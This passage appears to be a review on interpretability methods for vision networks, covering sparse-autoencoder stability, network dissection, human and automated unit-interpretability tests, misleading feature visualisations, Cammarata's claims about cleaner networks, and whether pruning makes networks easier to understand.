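The directions an SAE learns also depend on how training starts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. When they paired the most similar directions across runs, the average similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Two researchers could therefore study the same network and list different concepts. Fel and colleagues proposed building each direction from a fixed set of typical responses, and reported much more stable dictionaries.

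Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability came from starting every run with the same dictionary, so the runs agreed before training began. When they gave the runs different starting points, on a language model, the archetypal dictionaries ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK ones. The ordinary dictionaries had moved steadily closer during training, which somewhat supports the view that they were finding real structure. An entry that reappears from different starting points is more credible than one that appears once, just as a protein is more credible when repeated analyses select it.

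Finally, the network may not rely on an entry even if people can interpret it. Sharma chose eight entries from a network that identifies aircraft, each with a recognisable theme such as landing gear or cabin windows. Blurring the area where an entry was most active, along with its surroundings, changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Setting the entry itself to zero across the whole image never changed the prediction.

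The blur is the more severe intervention. It can cover nine of the 49 positions and removes everything visible there, while the other intervention removes one of 8,192 entries. Other entries may carry much of the same evidence, as near-duplicate filters did in AlexNet. Sharma's result shows that these entries are not decisive on their own, but the network may still use them. It also shows that an entry's strongest images can identify an important part of the picture without showing how much the entry contributes.

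Experiments that change entries can provide better evidence. Pach and colleagues connected an SAE to the image-processing part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it a blank white image, asked for a love poem and raised the value of an entry for pencils, and the poem became one about pencils. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses the same approach to name entries, activating an entry while the model processes a blank image and prompting the model to describe the image. These experiments show that later parts of the model can respond to an entry, but because they force it to an unusual value, they don't show how much it matters in ordinary photographs.

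Kim and colleagues studied a transformer that associated graffiti with freight cars because the two often appear together in ImageNet. They found an entry for graffiti among those active for a single freight-car image and removed it. They did the same for misleading clues in other classes, seven in all. The network became better at telling real members of these classes from images that contained only the misleading clue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

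## Does a filter mean the same thing in every image?

If a filter responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, its presence on a list of selected filters doesn't show which of the two it responded to. Lemhadri and colleagues' proposal would still hold with a few such exceptions, but if these filters are common, a list of filters has much the same fault as a list of pixels, because the same item can mean different things in different images. Researchers have compared filters with labelled objects, asked people to predict what a filter responds to, and studied single filters closely. Their conclusions differ a good deal, partly because they define "interpretable" differently.

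### Comparing filters with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each filter on how well it picks out one kind of thing in a picture. They merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden. People had outlined the objects, parts and materials in many of these images and given others a single label for a texture or a scene. Software added eleven colour names. In total, Broden covers more than a thousand concepts.

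For each filter, the method finds the level that the filter's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks every pixel where the response is above that level. Finally, it compares the marked pixels, M, with the pixels L that carry a particular label, such as "dog":

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, in L or in both)

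IoU stands for intersection over union, and it is calculated from pixel counts across all images with labels of the relevant type. If a filter's strong responses cover 600 pixels, dogs cover 1,000, and 400 pixels belong to both, the score is 400/1,200, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. They label each filter with its highest-scoring concept and measure a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its filters detect.

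A threshold higher than 0.04 would exclude some good detectors. If sky fills 5% of all pixels, a filter whose strong responses all fell on sky would still score only about 0.5/5, or 0.1. But such a low threshold also lets in filters with mixed responses. When M and L are equally large, an overlap of 8% is enough, so the other 92% of the filter's strong responses can fall on anything. Each filter also keeps only its best label, so one that responded equally to cats and cars would count as a detector for whichever scored slightly higher. A high count therefore shows that many filters respond to something people have a word for, but they may respond to other things as well. However, Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold left the ranking of networks much the same.

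Online workers also checked the labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The workers saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they accepted a description that a person had written earlier. For those 194, they accepted the method's label 71% of the time, while a second group of workers accepted the human description 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method's labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found in that layer.

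The method labeled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines". Both labels may fit the same patches. But if the unit also responds to window blinds, only the "crosswalk" label makes that response look like a mistake or a second meaning, because blinds are also horizontal lines. The number of meanings a filter seems to have therefore depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe it.

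### Mixing the units

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Some earlier researchers had reported that the mixtures were just as easy to interpret. If so, there would be little reason to select single units rather than any other combination of responses.

To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer. In a layer with two units whose responses are a and b, a 45-degree rotation produces two new units with responses (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a was the response to stripes and b the response to wheels, the first new unit responds to both, and the second responds positively to wheels and negatively to stripes. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so no information is lost and the network's output stays exactly the same.

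A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced it more. So training had aligned many concepts with individual units, although a rotated network would have classified images equally well.

This matters for filter selection because the Lasso's penalty depends on the choice of units. For example, responses of 5 and 0 have absolute values that sum to 5. After a 45-degree rotation, the same point has coordinates of about 3.5 and −3.5, whose absolute values sum to about 7.1. Anyone who penalises filters assumes that filters are the right units to count, and the rotation test gives that assumption some support. But the test compares the original units only with random mixtures of them, so learned combinations could still be better than either. It also does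 not measure how many of the original units have just one meaning.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a test that doesn't depend on a list of labels. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then has to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

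More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks, covering 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some pairs had similar designs, but one network was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. In another pair, only one network was trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input.

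People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were real photographs. Network size, training data, architecture and training method made little difference, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet. Synthetic examples helped less than photographs for every network, and resistance training improved only the results with synthetic examples.

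Even 80% is generous, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply, and they dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic examples, people were close to guessing after the first step down. In a collection of 1.2 million images, 12,000 lie above the 99th percentile, so photographs near that percentile were still among those the unit responded to most. The units that people understood best in the easy test did not reliably remain the best understood in the harder ones.

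A unit might do one thing when it responds strongly and another when it responds moderately. The harder test would then be unfair, because the examples would illustrate the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate cluster of very strong responses and found that the responses tailed off smoothly, which makes this explanation less likely. A filter on a selected list influences the network at all response strengths, so if people understand it only when it responds most strongly, that is a serious limitation.

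This test measures how well people can predict a unit's response from pictures, though, and a unit can do well without having a single meaning. If the nine examples show four cats and five cars, people can tell that a new car is a better match than a plate of food, so a unit with two unrelated meanings could get a perfect score. A unit that responds consistently to a subtle texture might still score poorly.

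In the same data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit responded and how well people predicted its responses, even though a unit that responds to few images might be expected to respond to something more specific and so be easier to understand. Whether the response was concentrated in one spot of the feature map or spread out also made no reliable difference.

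### Replacing the participants with a program

Human tests are expensive. Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore had a program do the same task. It relies on DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgements. For a new photograph q, the program calculates

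Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples and s is the average similarity between q and a set of examples. If q⁺ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.3 for q⁺ and −0.1 for q⁻. The difference between them, 0.4, is positive, so the program favours the right answer. The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

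MIS closely matches the human results, with a correlation of 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. Because each human score comes from only 30 people, even a perfect measure would reach just 0.82 for single units. The researchers also used MIS to pick the 42 most and 42 least interpretable untested units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 new participants. People did better on the units rated most interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on those rated least interpretable, much as MIS had predicted.

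Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, so the examples were almost useless for predicting their responses. Checking for these units first would help anyone selecting filters from such a network.

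More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When a single ResNet-50 was trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the images, then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. That may make the units harder to understand, or it may only make the images that activate each unit most strongly look less alike, which is what MIS measures.

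Scores started high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of a network's depth, rose through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. The human test had found a clear link with depth in only two of nine networks, both trained on the larger collection of web images. Width is a bigger problem for filter sparsity, because units tended to be more interpretable in wider convolutional and linear layers. Superposition would explain this, since fewer concepts have to share a unit in a wider layer. Width often correlates with depth, so the cause isn't certain, but Zimmermann and colleagues suggest widening layers to make a network easier to interpret. They also tried two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic advantage over the original units.

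### Synthetic pictures that mislead

Many descriptions of filters rely on feature visualisation. An algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the filter's response. The result often looks like a dreamlike version of an object, and researchers have commonly taken it as a picture of what the filter detects.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how the unit normally behaves. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that checks whether the input looks like a natural photograph or like an image the visualisation algorithm generates as it runs. Photographs produce the unit's usual response. The algorithm's images produce a response to a pattern the designer chose, so the visualisation shows that pattern, which could be the Mona Lisa. The check was right 99.49%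 of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Those networks had been deliberately altered, but ordinary ones have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues looked at the final units of an unmodified InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class. If the network processed a synthetic image of a crocodile the way it processes a photograph of one, the two should activate many of the same units. In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image's activations were no more similar to those of crocodile photographs than the activations of photographs of other classes were.

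Geirhos and colleagues also found whole filters in several ResNets that never responded to any ImageNet training image, much like the silent filters that Mehta and colleagues studied. Visualisations of these filters looked as meaningful as any others, so a person who saw only the pictures could name filters that play no part in classifying photographs. Geirhos and colleagues raise the same objection to network dissection, which also considers what activates a unit but not what later layers do with its response. They still consider visualisation useful, and their results don't affect tests that use real photographs as examples.

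### The cat-and-car filter, reconsidered

Misleading visualisations are also part of a recent argument that filters are more consistent than most researchers believed. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. This unit became the standard example of a polysemantic unit. They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into several units for dogs, and took this as a sign that the network had stored the car across unrelated units, from which later layers could recover it.

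In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now argues that they misread both. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), the cat-and-car unit responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Foxes' faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it. Under this description, the unit has one meaning, which doesn't match people's categories of animals and vehicles.

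The flames and water are better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have predicted them from the old description. The rounded shapes also help, because their negative responses show which inputs count against the unit's pattern, even though InceptionV1 replaces those responses with zero before they reach later layers. Still, "V shape" is a loose description, and many photographs contain a V somewhere. The evidence would be more convincing if someone collected photographs with and without a prominent V, including cats with round faces, and reported how often the unit responded as expected.

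In the car circuit, Cammarata found that no later unit uses the supposed combination of dog units. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that these units detect whether something faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. The car signal passes through them to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The units had looked like dog detectors because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so the visualisation algorithm tended to produce dogs. Cammarata knows of no second published example of such a circuit.

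Cammarata also improved the network's architecture. In the original InceptionV1, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the new network, with the same amount of training data and the same model size, 99–100% were. DeepTech深科技 identifies the new network as a ConvNeXt, a design that includes residual connections, which let information skip a layer. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly easy to interpret. A larger version might have separate units for different kinds of car where a small one has a single unit for cars in general.

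Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd combinations by "recursive generalization", in which a unit gradually extends from one thing to related ones. In 高's illustration, a unit starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, to round objects, to dogs in fields of flowers and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but a strong response could then indicate a flower in one photograph and broccoli in another. A reader of a filter list needs to rule out this ambiguity. If Cammarata is right about the V-shape unit, it could go on such a list with a single label, whereas the flower unit would need a brief account of how it spread from one thing to the next.

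Critics have mostly addressed the essay's wider conclusions. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. None of these objections is about the V shape or the retrained vision networks. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and accepts that combinations of units may matter too.

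Later work on language models gives mixed evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons to process each piece of text, though these make up a smaller share of the total.

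### Why the 2023 and 2026 results disagree

Zimmermann and colleagues' participants found ConvNeXt slightly harder to predict than GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet scored higher on MIS than the other 834 networks. But Cammarata could read almost nothing in the last layer of the same GoogLeNet and almost everything in a ConvNeXt.

The ConvNeXt in the human test had about 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, while Cammarata's was about GoogLeNet's size. This difference is unlikely to fully explain the different results if Cammarata's networks really are readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. The choice of layers may matter more. Cammarata's figure of 99–100% is for the last layer, whereas the human test drew units from many layers, including some that only rescale the responses of others. But the human test found no significant effect of depth in GoogLeNet, and people should have had more trouble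 with its late layers than its early ones if the late layers are as confusing as Cammarata says.

The judges and their tasks also differed. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had 18 pictures and no special training. They only had to match images, not name anything, so they could do well on GoogLeNet's mixed units without understanding them. Cammarata has studied these networks for years and could look at what suppresses a unit, trace its connections and use AI agents to run experiments on it. This could reveal a real pattern that an untrained person would miss, such as a V shared by a fox and a jet of water, but it also gives a determined researcher more chances to find a pattern that isn't there.

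A shared test would need the original GoogLeNet, Cammarata's altered version and the larger ConvNeXt from 2023, with units drawn at random from every layer. Someone using Cammarata's methods would write an explanation of each unit. People who had not seen the unit would then use the explanation to predict which of two new photographs activates it more. The photographs should include moderate responses as well as extreme ones, and some should be chosen to mislead, such as a round-faced cat for the V-shape unit. The explainer should also receive some randomly rotated units without knowing which they are. If those were almost as easy to explain, good explanations would be weak evidence that the network's own units are special.

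If Cammarata is right, people should do much better on the altered network's last layer than on the original's, and still do well at the 85th percentile. Similar scores for both would suggest that the improvement came from better tools and more patient reading. MIS could provide a quick first comparison, but it might underrate units like the V-shape detector, because a fox and a jet of water don't look much alike overall. Cammarata has already used a similar test on 200 language-model neurons. DeepTech深科技 reports that 76% of new examples written to match an explanation strongly activated the neuron, compared with 11% of similar examples that should not have.

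### Architecture and the number of filters

Even if the shared test came out in Cammarata's favour, it would not show that filter sparsity makes a network easier to understand. Cammarata kept the network the same size and credits the gain to architectural changes that help deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still messy.

It isn't clear which changes are responsible. Residual connections alone cannot be enough, because ResNet-50 has them and still has the filter for clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues traced that filter's two responses to different inputs from the previous layer and could separate them almost completely. This would be surprising if one shared shape caused both, though someone might still find a shape that clocks and cauliflowers share, as Cammarata did for cats and cars.

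In one experiment, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten units were interpretable but had become more general. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten units for curves at different angles, and two others covered most kinds of round shape. If a shortage of units forces unrelated concepts together, these ten should have been very hard to interpret.

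This is some evidence that a small set of filters need not consist of arbitrary mixtures like the stripes-or-wheels filter that the Lasso would prefer. But it comes from a single layer that handles simple shapes, which are easier to merge sensibly than clocks and cauliflowers. The ten units also give less detail than the original ones, because a reader can tell from them only that the network detected a curve or a ring, not the angle of the curve.

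## Does pruning a trained network make it easier to understand?

Cammarata's ten-unit layer learned its few general units from scratch, but pruning starts from a trained network. Engineers already prune for efficiency, so if pruning also made networks easier to understand, interpretability would require almost no extra work.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three ways pruning might affect interpretability. It might help by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function. It might hurt if a smaller network has to mix its concepts together. Or removing weights that the network doesn't need for accuracy might make no difference to interpretability.

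### Counting interpretable units in a shrinking network

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then pruned it in rounds. In each round, they removed the 20% of remaining weights that were closest to zero. They then reset the other weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) were left. Because training restarted from an early point, the smaller network could learn new features instead of having to keep the old ones.

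After each round, they applied network dissection to 2,048 units near the end of the network. This method compares where a unit responds strongly with regions that people have labelled. They counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap score exceeded 0.05. They ran the whole experiment three times, each with different random starting weights.

The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they detected stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained. Accuracy also matched the original network's up to that point. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy had dropped by one percentage point and both counts were falling. Object and scene concepts were more likely to disappear than simpler ones. The counts never rose noticeably, so Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning neither harms nor improves interpretability until it harms accuracy.

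The total stayed steady, but some individual units changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so a little over half of the original labels still applied. These changes may come from retraining the network from an early state rather than from pruning. Frankle and Bau give no comparable figure for an unpruned network that they reset and retrained.

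Such a count would also miss units that come to respond to fewer concepts, which is one of the improvements people hope for. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and, less often, to car wheels, and pruning removes the connections that produced its response to wheels. If its overlap with "dog" was already above 0.05, the unit counts once as interpretable both before and after pruning. The result is good evidence that pruning didn't create many new detectors, but weaker evidence that it left the existing ones as mixed as before.

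Frankle and Bau removed only single weights, so all 2,048 units remained. They pointed out that removing whole filters might have quite different effects.

### Three ways to prune GoogLeNet

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, the network with the highest average interpretability score in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey. They pruned it in three ways, by removing single weights, whole filters, or input channels. Removing input channels stops a filter from receiving some of the previous layer's feature maps. For example, a 3-by-3 filter that loses 40 of its 64 input maps keeps 216 of its 576 weights and still produces a feature map.

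The networks were retrained for about 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, and then scored with MIS, an automated test of whether example images predict what activates a unit. Across the pruned networks, the correlation between MIS and the share of weights removed was 0.092, so the share removed accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the scores.

A single correlation could hide a real effect. If removing filters raised the score and removing weights lowered it, the two trends could cancel out. The correlation could also miss an effect if the score rose with moderate pruning and fell again with heavy pruning. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.80 at pruning rates of 0%, 40% and 80% have zero correlation with the rate. The result does rule out a strong, steady improvement as networks get sparser.

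The networks that von Rad and Seuffert did not retrain raise more doubt about the measure itself. Some had high MIS scores even though they classified only about 0.1% of images correctly, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert suggest that a network that mainly distinguishes colours could produce this result. A person could easily predict which of two photographs would activate a unit that responds to green, even if the network's classifications were useless.

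This is consistent with the definition of MIS, which concerns only what activates a unit, but it makes the score a risky way to judge pruning. If pruning destroyed a network's shape detectors and spared its colour detectors, the average score could rise even though the network performed worse and its decisions were no easier to explain.

Von Rad and Seuffert also measured MIS in the network's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. The scores were consistently low, although they had expected high ones because the images that activate a unit most should mostly show its class. In three pruned networks, they found no meaningful correlation between how accurately the network recognised a class and the MIS of its unit. One possible reason is that MIS depends on visual similarity, so a unit that correctly groups restaurant photographs that look very different may score badly.

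After they removed 60% of the weights by cutting input channels, the network reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, better than the original network. They suspected the extra training might explain this, so they trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more epochs, and it reached 72.1%. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of pruning came from the longer training. The same could be true of an apparent benefit for interpretability, but they do not report an MIS score for the unpruned network with the extra training.

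### The nodes behind one decision

Pruning could make a network easier to understand without making its units more readable, if the network then used fewer units for each decision. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* using class circuits, which are small sets of nodes that reproduce a model's decision about one class when all other nodes are fixed at their average values.

Zhang studied DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and counted 74,160 nodes in it, including its hidden units and the outputs of its other internal steps. To find the circuit for American alligators, an algorithm gives each node a learned number mᵢ and minimises

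decision error + λ Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)

The function σ turns mᵢ into a value between 0 and 1, and a node stays in the circuit if mᵢ is positive. The second term therefore works much like the Lasso's penalty, with nodes in place of columns. The decision error measures how often the circuit disagrees with the full network about whether an image shows an alligator. If the network mistakes a log for an alligator, the circuit should make the same mistake, since its purpose is to explain the network.

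A circuit can look simple because it does a poor job, so Zhang compares circuits at matched fidelity, meaning that they reproduce their own networks equally well. Simple agreement would be a misleading measure of this. Suppose a badly damaged network sees alligators in only 10 of 100 test images. A circuit that always answers "no alligator" agrees with it 90% of the time without explaining anything. Zhang uses Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

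κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the actual agreement and e is the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated. For the circuit that always says no, both are 0.9, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the networks' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until they were down to that level. The original network's alligator circuit shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8% in this step.

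Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. When most nodes are fixed at their average values, this rescaling amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang limited the amplification as a further precaution, because otherwise the pruned networks' circuits could look smaller than the original network's.

Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size multiplied by the size of the activations they receive. Zhang then finetuned the pruned networks (trained them further at a low learning rate) for two epochs, and finetuned an unpruned copy the same way as a control.

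| | Original | Finetuned only | 70% pruned, finetuned | 90% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in an average class circuit | 15.0% | about 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | not reported | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity measure divides units into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. It then compares the strength of the connections between groups with that in a network whose weights are randomly placed. The measure doubled at 70% pruning and almost quadrupled at 90%. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that the network had separated into parts with different jobs.

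There is no sign in the class circuits that pruning made the networks easier to understand. Zhang pruned four networks with Wanda, then retrained two on labels and the other two to imitate the original network. In these four, the average circuit was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the original, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes on top of about 11,100. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes, relative to their size, as before pruning.

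The circuits had about a third as many weights after pruning to 70% sparsity, and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning to 70% leaves only 30% of the weights throughout the network, so any fixed set of nodes would lose about two thirds of its weights. The circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

The best argument for calling the pruned circuits simpler is that they have fewer connections to trace, whatever the reason. But this helps only a little. A transformer of this size has about 85 million weights in its main layers, so an average class circuit would shrink from roughly 19 million weights to 2 million, and there would still be over 11,000 nodes to interpret.

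Zhang found that these circuits, though large, contain what the network needs for a class. Pruning to 70% without finetuning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the original alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring weights this way reversed 93% of the damage from Wanda, measured by the network's confidence in the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%.

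Zhang's results are stronger evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits than that it enlarges them. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the finetuned network with 70% of its weights removed kept 50%, and the one with 90% removed kept almost none. Pruned networks may therefore need larger circuits only because this kind of test damages them more. When Zhang replaced the nodes' values with values from other images instead, one network with 70% of its weights removed still had larger circuits than the original, but its counterpart with 90% removed no longer differed clearly from the original.

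The study applies only indirectly to convolutional filters because it concerns removing single weights from transformers, which leaves every node in place. Pruning whole filters would also remove nodes, and Zhang lists this kind of structured pruning as untested.

### Separating pruning from extra training

Zhang's finetuned control shows how easily someone could mistake the effects of training for those of pruning. One measure for single units is how well a unit's response separates one class from the others, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The most important units near the end of the original network averaged 0.853. Finetuning without pruning lowered the average to 0.773, while pruning to 70% and finetuning lowered it to 0.791. The pruned network's units were therefore slightly more specific than the control's, although comparing them only with the original network would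 suggest that pruning made units less specific.

Even that small gain did not carry over to DeiT-B, an earlier transformer of the same size, where pruning made the units slightly less specific than finetuning alone did. Across Zhang's measures of units, sparse autoencoder entries and heat maps, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons.

Several studies of heat maps lack this control. A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked online workers which of two heat maps looked more reasonable, one from an unpruned VGG-16 or one from a pruned version. Among those with a preference, 53.4% chose the pruned network's heat map when that network kept half its convolutional weights, and 47.1% did when it kept a thirty-second of them. The workers agreed with one another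 only slightly more than chance.

Merkle and colleagues retrained each pruned network until it stopped improving, but they don't describe any extra training for the unpruned one. The half-size network was also more accurate than the original. The slight preference for the half-size network's heat maps could therefore come from the pruning, the extra training or the higher accuracy.

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a heat map fell on the labelled object. They found "sweet spots" where both this measure and accuracy improved, at 15% of weights removed for ResNet18 and 25.8% for ResNet50. A vision transformer had no sweet spot, and its scores on one type of heat map generally got worse with pruning. Each round of pruning also added a complete round of training, so the extra training could explain these sweet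 spots too. Testing many pruning levels on several networks will also produce a few good results by chance.

Pruning can concentrate a network's heat maps on fewer pixels while making its features harder to interpret. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that recognised ten classes, resetting its weights to their starting values before each retraining. Removing 10% to 20% of the weights concentrated the heat maps on fewer pixels. They also used an algorithm to extract recurring patterns from the network's responses to parachutes. In the unpruned network, these patterns were mostly bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, canopies increasingly appeared with water and unrelated textures, and by 70% most of the patterns were mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.2% before pruning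 and 84.0% after removing 70% of the weights.

At 50% to 70% pruning, one type of heat map was most accurate at identifying the pixels that mattered to the network. A person who relied on it would have concluded that heavy pruning made the network easier to explain. The extracted patterns suggest the opposite, but Suwal and colleagues judged them by eye and for only one class.

### A higher share without a clearer filter

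Pruning whole filters can improve an interpretability score without changing any of the filters that remain. Frankle and Bau anticipated this, suggesting that if the removed filters were never necessary, a network might keep the same number of interpretable units and so have a higher percentage of them.

Suppose 800 of a network's 2,048 units (39%) are interpretable, and an engineer deletes 600 of the others without changing the network's accuracy. The interpretable share rises to 55% (800 of 1,448). This increase is a selection effect, because the remaining units respond to the same things as before.

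The share of interpretable units could even rise while their number fell. If retraining made 40 of the 800 interpretable units harder to interpret and none easier, 760 of the remaining 1,448 units would still be interpretable, or 52%. With only the percentages before and after, this would look like a large improvement.

The rise to 55% could still count as a gain. Someone who has to account for every unit, perhaps to certify a medical device, now has 648 unexplained units instead of 1,248. Lemhadri and colleagues proposed giving people fewer filters to examine, which does not require each filter to become clearer.

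How much pruning helps depends on what the deleted units did. Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit's contribution to the network's decisions can be added up. The 800 interpretable units contribute 60%, the 600 that the engineer will delete contribute 2%, and the remaining 648 contribute 38%. Deleting the 600 raises the share of units that are interpretable from 39% to 55%, but raises those units' share of the total contribution only from 60% to about 61% (60 out of 98). So when pruning is harmless because the deleted units did little, it barely increases how much of the network's decisions a person can explain. An analyst could have achieved nearly the same by checking that those 600 units hardly mattered and ignoring them.

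Pruning would improve interpretability more if the deleted filters had contributed to the network's output and interpretable filters took over their function during retraining. To detect this, researchers would have to track individual filters through pruning and retraining, measuring how interpretable each one is and how much it contributes. They would also need to compare the results with an unpruned network given the same extra training.

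The example also assumes that pruning removes only uninterpretable units, which ordinary methods are not designed to do. Deleting 600 units at random would leave the share of interpretable units at about 39%. If 400 of the 600 were interpretable, the share would fall to 28%. This could plausibly happen, because most of the filters that Abbasi-Asl and Yu's method removed first from AlexNet's early layers responded to colour, and colour filters are among the easiest to name.

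### Which filters survive

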